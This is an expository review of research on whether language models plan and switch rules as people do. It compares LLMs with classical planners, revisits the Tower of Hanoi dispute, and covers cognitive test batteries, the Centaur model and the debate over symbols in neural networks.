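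A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, however hard the question. To state directly where the disks are after 20 moves of the Tower of Hanoi, it would have to work through all 20 moves within that computation. If it writes down the positions after every move, it only has to apply one move to the previous line to get the next. Written reasoning, the text that a model produces before its answer, can therefore serve as working memory. Developers now train "reasoning models" to write a lot of it by rewarding correct final answers.

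*BeyondBench* (2025) describes a failure on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The small model Qwen3-4B listed moves for a seven-disk tower, and the first 22 were correct. Move 23 illegally put disk 5 on the peg that held the smaller disk 3. The list ended at move 63 with a statement that every disk had arrived, although the puzzle takes at least 127 moves.

A language model can get more memory by writing more text, without changing its weights. This answers Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection that nobody can give a network more memory without turning it into a different machine. But the text has a maximum length, and any mistake stays in it and can cause errors in every later step.

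### What a planner does

In a formal planning task, a state is a list of the facts that are currently true. An action needs certain facts, removes some and adds others. Murray, Dervovic and colleagues (2026), in *GenePlan*, give the rule for the next state:

new state = (old state − facts removed) + facts added

An action is legal only if the old state contains every fact it needs. A plan is valid if every action is legal when its turn comes and the final state contains the goal. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, use the example of a truck that has to deliver a package from Paris to London:

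| Action | Facts it needs | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | | truck in Paris, package in Paris |
| load | truck in Paris, package in Paris | truck in Paris, package in truck |
| drive | truck in Paris, road from Paris to London | truck in London, package in truck |
| unload | truck in London, package in truck | truck in London, package in London |

Driving first would also be legal, but the truck would arrive empty and have to go back.

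A classical planner is a program that finds such plans by searching through states. It accepts any task written in the Planning Domain Definition Language, a standard notation. One file gives the rules of a domain, such as truck deliveries, and another gives the objects, starting state and goal of a single task. The example has only six possible states. A task with ten cities, three trucks and ten packages would have about 138 trillion, so a planner needs some way to decide which states to explore first.

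Many planners estimate how far each state is from the goal by pretending that actions never remove facts. In this simplified world the truck is still in Paris after it has driven to London. Loading the package, driving to London and unloading take one action each, so the estimate is three, which is correct here. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, tested an estimate of this kind on 423 problems from three domains and found an average correlation of 0.93 with the length of the shortest plan. Like Soar with its general-purpose rules, a classical planner uses a single search procedure for every task, but someone has to state the task.

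### "LLMs can't plan"

The standard early test of language models was PlanBench, which Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues published in 2023. Its best-known problems come from Blocksworld, in which the solver rearranges stacks of lettered blocks, moving one at a time and only if nothing lies on top of it. These problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps, yet the models of the time mostly failed them. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) attributes such failures to the need to keep track of the blocks over many dependent steps and to recover when an action makes a later one impossible.

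Kambhampati argued that language models are sophisticated pattern matchers that write fluent, plan-like text without working out whether the steps fit together. He thought they could still help by proposing ideas for a separate program to check. One of the strongest pieces of evidence was a version of Blocksworld with meaningless names for every fact and action. The new names make no difference to a classical planner, because the structure of the problem is the same. But the models failed almost completely, apparently because they had been relying on what words like "stack" suggest.

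PlanGPT, a model trained specially for planning, learned from 70,000 problems per training set, but it needed a separate model for each domain and couldn't handle problems with more than a certain number of objects. Abdelkader and colleagues found that PlanGPT did no better than a greedy search, which takes the first plan it finds.

### A harder test

Corrêa and colleagues show that the conclusion no longer holds for newer models. They took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new tasks in each, so no model could have seen the solutions. The tasks were much larger than PlanBench's, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld and some plans of more than 1,000 steps. Each model received the two files for a task, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools. A standard program checked every plan.

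They compared the models with three classical planners, each of which had 30 minutes per task on one processor core. Scorpion Maidu and DecStar had won parts of the 2023 competition, and LAMA is a common baseline. In a second version of every task, the researchers replaced all the names with random strings.

| Solver | Solved with normal names (of 360) | Solved with scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
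| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

Valid plans from the models included several of more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 produced one of 1,729. Any claim that language models in general can't produce long, valid plans is therefore false. The margin between Gemini 3.1 Pro and the best planner is less secure, as the results for each domain show:

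| Domain | Task | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini, scrambled | GPT-5 | GPT-5, scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | restack blocks | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack | make and serve sandwiches, allowing for allergies | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile | robots paint a pattern on a floor | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic | a lift delivers passengers | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
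| Rovers | planetary rovers collect samples and send data | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban | push boxes onto targets | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner | collect spanners and tighten nuts at a gate | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport | vehicles deliver packages | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Scorpion Maidu in four domains and lost in the other four. Excluding Childsnack, it solved 201 tasks to the planner's 211. Chance also affects the scores, since each model had only one attempt. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more Transport tasks with scrambled names than with normal ones, and Gemini 3 Pro solved four more in Blocksworld, though random strings are very unlikely to have made the tasks easier. The best models and the best planners perform about equally well overall but have different strengths.

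### Recognition, cost and guarantees

A model might do well on scrambled tasks by recognising the original puzzle. Corrêa and colleagues checked Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning and found that it often did recognise the puzzle, for example identifying Sokoban from the pattern of pushing things around a grid. It consistently recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner. Scrambling reduced the number of tasks it solved by seven in each group, from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. If its success depended on recognition, the drop should have been larger in the domains it didn't recognise. The equal drops are fairly good evidence that it doesn't need to identify a domain to plan in it.

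Names still affect performance, especially in the weaker models. When the names were scrambled, GPT-5 solved a quarter fewer tasks and DeepSeek-R1 solved two fifths fewer. Debnath and colleagues renamed the facts in small Blocksworld problems step by step, and a language model's success rate fell from 67.5 percent to 40 percent once every fact was renamed. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote far more on scrambled tasks than on normal ones and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens, so running out of tokens may explain some of its lost successes. People also reason better about familiar situations than abstract ones, so relying on familiar words doesn't by itself distinguish language models from people.

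The computing resources these models need are a stronger objection to using them as planners. The classical planners often needed only seconds on one core, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of memory on graphics processors. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that the model uses orders of magnitude more energy. That is a good reason for a delivery company to prefer a classical planner, but it doesn't tell us whether the model plans.

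Language models also don't guarantee that a plan is valid, or that they will find a plan if one exists. A program can catch invalid plans, at least if the task has been written formally. The study also accepted valid plans of any length, and classical planners are still decisively better at finding the shortest one. Language models do differ from planning algorithms in these ways, but people offer no such guarantees either, and in Altmann and Trafton's data people made many unnecessary moves on the Tower of Hanoi.

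### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025 researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which many readers took as proof that reasoning models don't reason. They tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles that could be made steadily longer. On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude solved five disks almost every time, but the models began to collapse at seven or eight. As the puzzles approached that point, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. The collapse came at about the same size even when the prompt included the solution algorithm.

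Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing, blamed the test for the models' failures. In River Crossing, one of the other puzzles, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but the Apple team had counted failures on these versions against the models. Lawsen also pointed out that some models had deliberately stopped listing Tower of Hanoi moves to keep their answers from getting too long. In a small trial, several models wrote a short program that solved Tower of Hanoi for 15 disks.

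The complaint about River Crossing was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped those items in a revised version. The point about length is weaker. At about ten tokens a move, a list for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens, which is within the 64,000 limit, and the models failed well before that. Shojaee and colleagues also report that the first wrong move with eight disks typically came about 40 or 50 moves into a solution of 255. A length limit could explain why a list stops early, but not why it contains an illegal move near the beginning. Textbooks have printed the program for decades, so writing it shows that a model knows the method but is little evidence that it could discover one.

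In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting from the current position, but the model still failed at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, often going back and forth with legal moves that made no progress. But the model solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which can take 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves solve the puzzle.

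Much of the collapse may come from small errors adding up. If a model gets 99 percent of moves right, its chance of a perfect run is 73 percent with five disks, 28 percent with seven, 8 percent with eight and practically zero with ten, even though its ability hasn't changed. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this on a ten-disk puzzle with shuffled disk labels and found that the fall in accuracy fits an accumulation of small random errors. But a steady error rate doesn't explain everything. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve, whereas with a steady error rate the first mistake should come at about the same point in both.

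If errors are the problem, correcting them should help. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had a language model solve the 20-disk tower, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single mistake. Each call to the model saw only the present position and made one move. The system repeated each call until one answer led its nearest rival by *k* votes. If the model is right with probability *p* and always makes the same mistake when wrong, the vote picks the right move with probability

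1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

When *p* is 0.99, a lead of three votes gives about a one in three chance of finishing the whole puzzle, and a lead of four raises the chance to 99 percent. Small models without long reasoning were good enough.

This is impressive execution, but the researchers had divided the task into steps, so the system didn't have to plan. The whole dispute is also partly about execution rather than planning. A solver that knows the recipe for the Tower of Hanoi has no choices to make and only has to carry out a long procedure. People would find that hard too without a board in front of them. The Apple test also counted one illegal move as complete failure, whereas someone moving wooden disks would see the mistake and put the disk back.

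### Longer puzzles and newer models

Newer models can solve harder puzzles, but their performance still drops as difficulty increases. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle at increasing levels of difficulty. All six solved the two easiest levels of the Tower of Hanoi, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the fourth. Results also varied oddly between puzzles. GPT-5 Pro did best on logic problems with many clauses, DeepSeek V3.2 was the only model to solve the hardest Rubik's Cube, and nearly all the models failed at every level of Sudoku.

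Utsho and colleagues argue that genuine reasoning should decline gradually, so a sudden drop suggests pattern matching. But their own formula for the chance of success produces a sudden drop even for a solver that understands the puzzle perfectly, because it raises the accuracy per step to the power of the number of steps, and that number doubles with each added disk. The uneven results across puzzles are better evidence that the models have learned some kinds of problem much more thoroughly than others.

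Models released after Gemini 3.1 Pro still struggle with some tasks that people find easy. *MindTopo* (2026) includes visual planning puzzles that involve things like knots and enclosures. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 82 percent of the easy puzzles, compared with almost all for people, and 18 percent of the hard ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which matched the best classical planners on formal tasks, averaged 4 percent on the visual planning puzzles.

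*LongPuzzleBench* (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with a human player on on-screen puzzles. In a puzzle about sorting nuts onto bolts, the model needed 65 changes from a position where the person needed 431 and restarted 17 times. In another, about unscrewing bolts, the person finished all eight hard levels, while no run by any model finished more than four. Agents often made moves that looked like progress but left the puzzle impossible to solve, as one bad push can in Sokoban.

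*Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) reports a physical version of this mistake. GPT-6 Astra had to make a robot open the top drawer of a cabinet and put a bowl inside. It opened the drawer, which then blocked the way to the bowl. The file for a formal planning task lists every fact that an action removes, but no such list exists for a real drawer, so the model has to work out before acting that opening it will block the path to the bowl.

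Everyday planning also involves constraints that interact. *LiveGeo* (2026) tested models on planning trips of several days, in which one incompatible choice spoiled the whole itinerary. No model got more than 9 percent right. This resembles the error problem in the Tower of Hanoi, except that trip planning has no set procedure to follow.

### Search or recipes?

A solver can succeed by searching or by applying a recipe that works for every task in a domain. In Blocksworld, one such recipe is to put every block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up. This needs no search but can take more moves than necessary. Gemini 3.1 Pro often used this recipe in its written reasoning, which Corrêa and colleagues describe overall as a mixture of such domain-specific methods and general problem solving.

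Many planning domains have good recipes. Murray and colleagues had GPT-4o write a Python program for each of eight domains, improving it through many rounds of testing. The programs took about half a second per task and scored 0.91 on a measure of plan quality, compared with 0.93 for the best classical planners. A recipe can be simple even when the number of states is enormous, so using one could give a language model a large advantage over a search program. This probably explains why the models did so well in Childsnack and Spanner, where the same few actions repeat.

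Recipes don't explain all the results. In Miconic, the lift can simply fetch the passengers one at a time, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro failed nine of the 45 tasks. Some of those plans run to more than 1,000 steps, so it more likely made errors in carrying out a long procedure. Sokoban has no simple recipe, and Gemini solved only a third of its tasks, fewer than Scorpion Maidu. But it solved nearly as many when the names were scrambled, which it probably could not have done without looking ahead at the consequences of a push.

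Written reasoning sometimes looks like search as well. Shojaee and colleagues extracted every complete solution that Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried while reasoning. On easy puzzles, the model often found the right solution early, then went on to try wrong ones. On medium-difficulty puzzles, it usually tried several wrong solutions before the right one. On the hardest, it often settled on a wrong solution early and never found a right one. This is trial and error, though less systematic than Soar's lookahead, which records and compares the outcome of each option.

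The text may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer. Shojaee and colleagues cite earlier studies that found mismatches between reasoning and final answers. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) found that the internal activity of language models trained on plans can distinguish legal from illegal actions even when their output probabilities don't. Similarly, Gemini 3.1 Pro may have used something it had learned about Spanner without writing the name.

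Bush and colleagues could test their Sokoban network's plan by altering it, but Corrêa and colleagues only read what the model wrote. Some evidence suggests that the writing helps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved more medium-sized puzzles with long written reasoning than without it, even when the researchers allowed both versions the same total amount of text. But a model could benefit from writing down positions and still choose its moves in a way that the text doesn't describe.

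## Do language models follow and switch rules as people do?

A language model that solves a planning puzzle captures planning only in the first sense, by performing the task. To reproduce human behaviour, it would also have to find the same problems difficult as people do and make the same mistakes. Laboratory tests of rule-following suit this comparison because they are short, have decades of human results, and often reveal the cause of a mistake. On the Stroop task, for example, someone who answers "red" when the word "red" is printed in blue ink has probably read the word instead of naming the ink colour.

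### Thirteen tasks and 54 models

Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, gave text versions of 13 psychological tasks to 54 open-weight language models, which anyone can download and run. The models ranged from 0.36 billion to 141 billion parameters. The human results for each task came from its source study. For most tasks, these included individual participants' records.

In their Stroop task, the prompt gives a colour word and a colour label that stands in for the ink, and the model has to name the label. The models were right 92.6 percent of the time when the word and label matched, and 55.5 percent when they clashed. People's accuracy fell only from 97.6 to 92.5 percent. On clashing items, the models answered with the word 38 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for people.

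Part of this gap may come from how the models answered. All but three had to respond without written reasoning, so they couldn't slow down over a clashing item to avoid a mistake, as people do. The text version also doesn't measure response time, the measure on which people show the effect most strongly.

The models had a different problem with the 2-back task, in which the participant sees a series of letters and says whether each one matches the letter two places earlier. Some letters are lures, which match a recent letter in the wrong position. Like people, the models said "match" more often to lures than to ordinary letters that matched nothing nearby. But they also said it to 33 percent of the ordinary letters, compared with 7 percent for people. They hardly distinguished real matches from lures, saying "match" only 5 percentage points more often to real matches, compared with 37 points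 for people.

Hou and colleagues also looked separately at the nine largest models (at least 27 billion parameters). In the flanker task below, the solver has to report the middle symbol in a row and ignore its neighbours. In the go/no-go task, the solver has to respond to one colour and hold back for another.

| Measure (percentage points, or percent of trials) | People | All 54 models | Nine largest |
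|---|---|---|---|
| Stroop: extra errors when word and colour clash | 5 | 37 | 9 |
| Flanker: extra errors when neighbours clash | 6 | 13 | 16 |
| 2-back: "match" to ordinary letters | 7 | 33 | 42 |
| Go/no-go: responses that should have been held back | 21 | 25 | 0 |
| Digit span: forward accuracy minus backward accuracy | 5 | 42 | 20 |

Larger models were much closer to people on the Stroop task but no closer on the 2-back task. On the go/no-go task they were less like people because they made no mistakes. With only nine models, these figures are uncertain, and the remaining Stroop gap could be zero. Even so, the results clearly show that performing better does not always make a model more like people.

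Written reasoning improved performance, but larger size did not. The three models that reasoned before answering were fairly small, with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Only these three separated real matches from lures better than people did and reached 80 percent accuracy on the 2-back task, with matches and non-matches weighted equally.

The comparison has other limits. Hou and colleagues didn't test any people on the text versions, so some of the differences may come from the change of format. The earlier letters stay visible in the 2-back task, which removes the memory load that makes it hard for people. Each model gave only one response per item, always the one it rated most probable, so the results don't show how much its answers vary. The study also left out closed models, which include the strongest ones. Its results are good evidence about fairly small models that answer at once,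 but much weaker evidence about systems such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which write thousands of words before they settle on a plan.

### Sorting cards

Written reasoning made an even larger difference on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, on which Milner's frontal patients kept sorting by the old rule. Hao, Alexandre and Yu (2025), in *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility*, gave a 64-card version to 30 people and to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which accept images as well as text. The rule changed after each run of ten correct cards, and people completed an average of 4.7 runs. When the models read descriptions of the cards and were told to reason step by step, GPT-4o completed 4.6 runs, Gemini 4.8 and Claude 5.0. People made 9.7 errors in total, and the models made between 8.3 and 10.3. When the models had to answer immediately, none averaged more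 than half a run.

Here too, written text can serve as working memory. A model that reasons before answering can write that colour has just failed and that it will try shape, and the text is still available to it when the next card arrives. On this reading, the text plays the same role as the prefrontal units in Rougier and colleagues' network.

To check that the models weren't just recalling a famous test, Hao and colleagues disguised it as a survey of alien planets, to be matched by orbit, atmosphere or number of moons. The results barely changed. Changing the instructions had a larger effect. The original prompt said that the rule would never combine several features. Without that sentence, Gemini fell from 4.8 runs to 2.6 and GPT-4o from 4.6 to 3.5, while Claude fell only from 5.0 to 4.7. When the cards were shown as pictures, Claude still completed 4.8 runs, but Gemini and GPT-4o completed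 fewer than three, and GPT-4o almost always counted six cards where there were five.

Hao and colleagues also told the models to act as if they had particular impairments. Claude completed only 1.5 runs when playing someone with poor inhibition. Hao and colleagues suggest that the models may have a cognitive architecture similar to the brain's, at least for switching rules. This is weak evidence, since a model trained on descriptions of patients with frontal lobe damage can imitate one. Hao and colleagues also warn that the imitations may reflect stereotypes. Rougier and colleagues, by contrast, got perseveration by removing units from their network, without telling it how to behave.

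Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, tested ten newer models, all using written reasoning on this task, and got much more varied results. In their version, a rule is complete after five correct cards in a row, and the score for that rule is five divided by the number of cards it took. Someone who needs seven cards scores 5/7, or 0.71. A harder version adds background colour as a fourth possible rule. Eleven people took the test twice, once with their earlier cards and feedback hidden and once with them visible, as they always were for the models.

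| | Text, three rules | Text, four rules | Images, three rules | Images, four rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, record hidden | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| People, record visible | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| GLM-4.5V | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
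| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.07 |

The best models score about as well as people in every column, which supports the 2025 result. The weaker ones fail in very different ways. Grok 4.1 Fast sorts cards well from descriptions but badly from pictures, so it probably has trouble reading the pictures rather than switching rules. GLM-4.5V's errors are the most like those of Milner's patients. In the text version with four rules, it never lost a rule it had found, but on 68 percent of the relevant turns it kept using a rule that feedback had already shown to be wrong. Qwen3-VL-235B both returned to rejected rules and abandoned correct ones.

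A second test in the same battery, a search for tokens hidden in boxes, shows the contrast with people more clearly. People's mistakes came mostly from forgetting which boxes they had opened, and showing them a record raised their average score from 0.90 to 0.98. The models always had the record, yet several scored near zero when the boxes appeared as a picture. Grok 4.1 Fast used about 51 of its 64 guesses on boxes that didn't exist.

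Haznitrama and colleagues then tested whether the versions of these tests that were hardest for people were also hardest for each model. GPT-5's ranking correlated with people's at 0.72 and Gemini 3 Pro's at 0.79, about as well as one person's ranking correlates with another's. The other eight models had correlations near zero or negative. Haznitrama and colleagues take the two high correlations as a sign that those models share some structure with human cognition, but say even a perfect match wouldn't show that a model thinks like a person. The second statement is safer, because the ranking covers only a few conditions and eleven people.

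### When a tool stops working

Language models now often work as agents, which choose software tools and act on the results. Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, adapted card sorting to test such agents. The agent gets a series of scheduling requests and three groups of tools that look equally suitable, but only one group works at a time. At three points in 90 turns, the working group may change without warning, and the agent learns of a change only when its calls start to fail.

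The main score multiplies the shares of calls that went to the working group after each change. GPT-5.5 averaged only 0.14. In one schedule, the first group worked, then the second, then the first again. GPT-5.5 sent about half its calls to the working group after each change, for a score of 0.27. But it completed every task after the last change, because it called the working group on each turn along with others. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had a higher average score, 0.25, but it completed only 39 percent of tasks when a group it had never needed became the working one. It often repeated the same failing routine.

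GPT-5.5 was therefore hedging more than perseverating. Someone sorting cards has to choose one pile, but an agent can try two tools at once with little penalty, which is a sensible precaution when tools fail without warning. Ye then added an instruction to reuse whatever had last worked and to change groups after a failure. GPT-5.5's score rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 0.38 to 0.74, while the two weaker models hardly improved. So the stronger models could switch cleanly, but didn't by default. Ye tested no people, and it isn't obvious that people would have done better than the models without the instruction.

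Differences in models, card formats, prompts and measures explain most of the disagreement between the studies. Hao and colleagues found that strong models switched rules as well as people did when the models wrote out their reasoning, the cards were described in text and the prompt ruled out complicated rules. Changing the model, the format or a sentence of the prompt could remove this result. The low scores Ye reported come partly from a measure that counts caution as failure. A claim that language models can or can't switch rules is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the model, format, prompt and measure.

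Perseveration also occurs in practical work. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, asked leading models to build a web page for practising chess positions in which one move wins. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code, but most often supplied impossible positions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, repeatedly failed without changing its approach, although its program already included a chess library that could have checked the positions. Mineault and colleagues attribute this persistence to missing training data, since written work rarely records people noticing that a method is failing and dropping it. This is only one example, and they expected later models to fix it. But they usefully distinguish how often a system fails from how it fails, because people can anticipate and correct human-like mistakes more easily than strange ones.

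### Centaur, a model trained on people's choices

Researchers can train a language model to behave like people, instead of testing whether an ordinary one already does. Marcel Binz and colleagues did this with Centaur, described in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They took Llama 3.1, an existing language model, and trained it further on records of more than 60,000 people making over 10 million choices in 160 psychology experiments. Each record describes in text the instructions, what the participant saw, what she chose and what happened next. Centaur learns to predict the choices.

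The usual measure of such predictions is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. Lower scores are better. A model that guesses evenly among four cards scores 1.39, and one that gives the chosen card a probability of 0.8 scores 0.22. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, reports that Centaur beat every model it was compared with, each designed for one kind of task. An early version of the Centaur paper called the model the first true unified model of human cognition. According to Pirolli, the published version softened this claim, and its abstract describes a model that predicts behaviour broadly as a first step towards a unified theory.

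A model can predict a person's choices well without behaving like her when it chooses for itself. Suppose a person chooses between two slot machines a hundred times. The left one pays better for the first 50 turns and the right one after that. She plays the left for 53 turns, notices the change, and plays the right for the other 47. A model that always predicts she will repeat her last choice gets only one of the 99 later choices wrong. But if the same model plays by itself, it never leaves its first machine. It predicts her well because it is always given her latest choice, but it contains nothing about why she switched.

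Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, applied this test to Centaur, first predicting choices and then playing by itself, with only its own choices to look back on. They used three tasks:

- In the slot machine task just described, Centaur predicted choices better than the Llama model it came from, but when it played by itself it adapted less to the change. In some runs it never switched. Llama predicted worse and behaved more like the pattern it was supposed to match.
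- In a second slot machine task, players have either one free choice or six. People explore more when they have six, since they can use what they learn. Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as a specialised model, but its own play didn't show this effect, although the task was in its training data.
- In card sorting, which wasn't in its training data, Centaur predicted students' choices less well than a specialised model with four adjustable numbers. Playing by itself, it made many more errors than the students, both by keeping a wrong rule and by dropping a right one.

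The specialised card-sorting model is simple enough to follow by hand. It divides its attention between colour, shape and number. After the feedback "correct", its attention moves 97 percent of the way towards the feature it has just used, and after "wrong", 66 percent of the way towards the other two. If nearly all its attention is on shape when the rule changes, a single "wrong" leaves about a third of it there, so the model may well sort by shape once more. It therefore produces human-looking perseveration without any training on text.

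The critique has weaknesses. In the first task, the choices that the models had to match came from a simple learning model, not from people. Centaur also had to name a card immediately. Far stronger models fail at card sorting under that condition, so its poor result may be due more to answering without reasoning than to training on human choices. The second task is the strongest evidence against Centaur, because Centaur had seen that experiment and was compared with real people.

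Binz and colleagues had also used Centaur in a way that doesn't require it to behave like a person when run on its own. They had another language model suggest how people were making a certain kind of decision, and turned the suggestion into a simple formal model. They then looked for choices that Centaur predicted and the simple model missed, and revised the simple model until it predicted as well as Centaur. They used Centaur to estimate how much of the behaviour was predictable, and the explanation came from the simple model, which people can read.

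Other critics object to inferring cognition from behaviour. Pirolli argues that Centaur leads away from unified theories of cognition and towards a unified model of behaviour with no cognition in it. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) points out that if outputs are the only test, a system that thinks and one that doesn't can pass equally well, and that Centaur's makers assume without argument that matching behaviour is enough. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) disputes that models of this type are general across domains. The argument about outputs is correct, but it applies just as much to symbolic models such as ACT-R and EPIC, which fit much of the same data despite making opposite assumptions. Unlike with Centaur, though, a modeller can state what each of these models assumes and so work out what result would count against it.

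### From shared effects to shared mechanisms

An effect in the same direction in people and language models is weak evidence that they share a mechanism, because many mechanisms predict it. Anyone or anything with more practice at reading words than at naming colours, including a student, the Stroop network of 1990 or a language model, is likely to do worse when the word clashes with the colour than when it matches. The size of the effect and the type of error rule out more possibilities. A model that answers with the word on more than a third of clashing trials has not reproduced the control that lets people get over 90 percent right.

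People's accuracy on the Stroop task is almost unrelated to how well they repeat digits (a correlation of 0.06). Among the 54 models that Hou and colleagues tested, the correlation was 0.44, probably because larger models do better at most things. The main dimension on which the models differed had a correlation of 0.80 with their size. People's uneven performance across tasks suggests that they have partly separate abilities, but the models' scores give little sign of the same divisions.

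But a mismatch doesn't prove that the mechanisms differ either. Grok 4.1 Fast failed the card test with pictures and passed it with descriptions. A person with poor eyesight would do the same, and that wouldn't show that she switches rules in an unusual way. Behaviour on a test depends on reading the question, understanding the instructions and giving the answer in the required form, as well as on the process being studied.

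Researchers can learn more by changing a model's internal activity, as Bush and colleagues did with their Sokoban network. Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, looked for the smallest part of a model's activity that it needs to judge whether an argument is valid. In Qwen3-8B, whose activity at each layer has 4,096 dimensions, that part had only two. When they removed it from a middle layer, the model judged arguments at about chance but largely kept its performance on a version of the Stroop task, on working memory and on multiplication. When they kept only that part of the layer's activity, the model could still judge arguments but did badly on the other tasks.

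Kean had previously found a network in the human brain that specialises in formal reasoning, separate from the regions for language and those that respond to demanding tasks in general. The model showed a similar division. These results don't establish that the brain and the model judge an argument by the same steps, and the experiment didn't test switching between rules. But this kind of evidence bears on mechanism more directly than any score on the card test, because it shows which activity the model depends on.

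## Have neural networks made symbols unnecessary?

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro can sort cards by a changing rule and solve planning puzzles, although nobody built rules with variables into them. Such tasks may not require symbols, or the models may have developed something like symbols during training. Both would lead to the same behaviour, so researchers have started to look for symbols inside the networks.

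### Three positions

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, distinguish three positions on how networks relate to symbols. Eliminativists, who hold one of these positions, want to explain thought in terms of units and weights, without symbols. They see a symbolic rule as a rough summary of what many units do together. In 2010 McClelland and his co-authors called symbolic theories "occasionally useful but often misleading".

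Implementationalists, including Fodor, Pylyshyn and Gary Marcus, think a network can only behave like a symbol system by implementing one. If they are right, a successful network is one way to build a symbolic mind, and psychologists can mostly ignore its units, as a programmer ignores transistors.

In 1988 Smolensky proposed an intermediate position, known as limitivism. It holds that networks approximate symbol systems but would match them exactly only in some limit, such as endless training or no noise. On this view, symbols belong in the theory because they describe how the network represents things, but predictions based on them will sometimes be wrong.

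O'Reilly and colleagues also look for a middle way, but they expect some parts of the brain to be more symbolic than others. A system that memorises every case can handle exceptions but not anything new. Treating each feature separately lets a system handle new combinations, but it then gets the exceptions wrong. They argue that older brain areas depend heavily on context, and that the prefrontal cortex comes closest to combining parts freely. On this view, people use the older areas first and turn to the slower prefrontal system when those fail. They give the example of a bad argument: a feather is light, what is light cannot be dark, so a feather cannot be dark. A reader needs context to see that "light" has two meanings, and has to hold one meaning fixed to see why the argument fails.

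### What a system computes, and how

A calculator and a schoolchild can both add 27 and 35. The rules of arithmetic describe what both compute. The child adds 7 and 5, writes down 2 and carries 1, while the calculator works in binary. The neuroscientist David Marr called what a system computes the computational level and the method it uses the algorithmic level. His third level, implementation, is the physical parts that do the work.

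Claims about symbols often leave unclear whether they describe behavior or the algorithm that produces it. For example, "people follow logical rules" may mean that people's answers usually agree with logic, or that people have rules in their heads and apply them step by step. Soar is based on the stronger, algorithmic claim.

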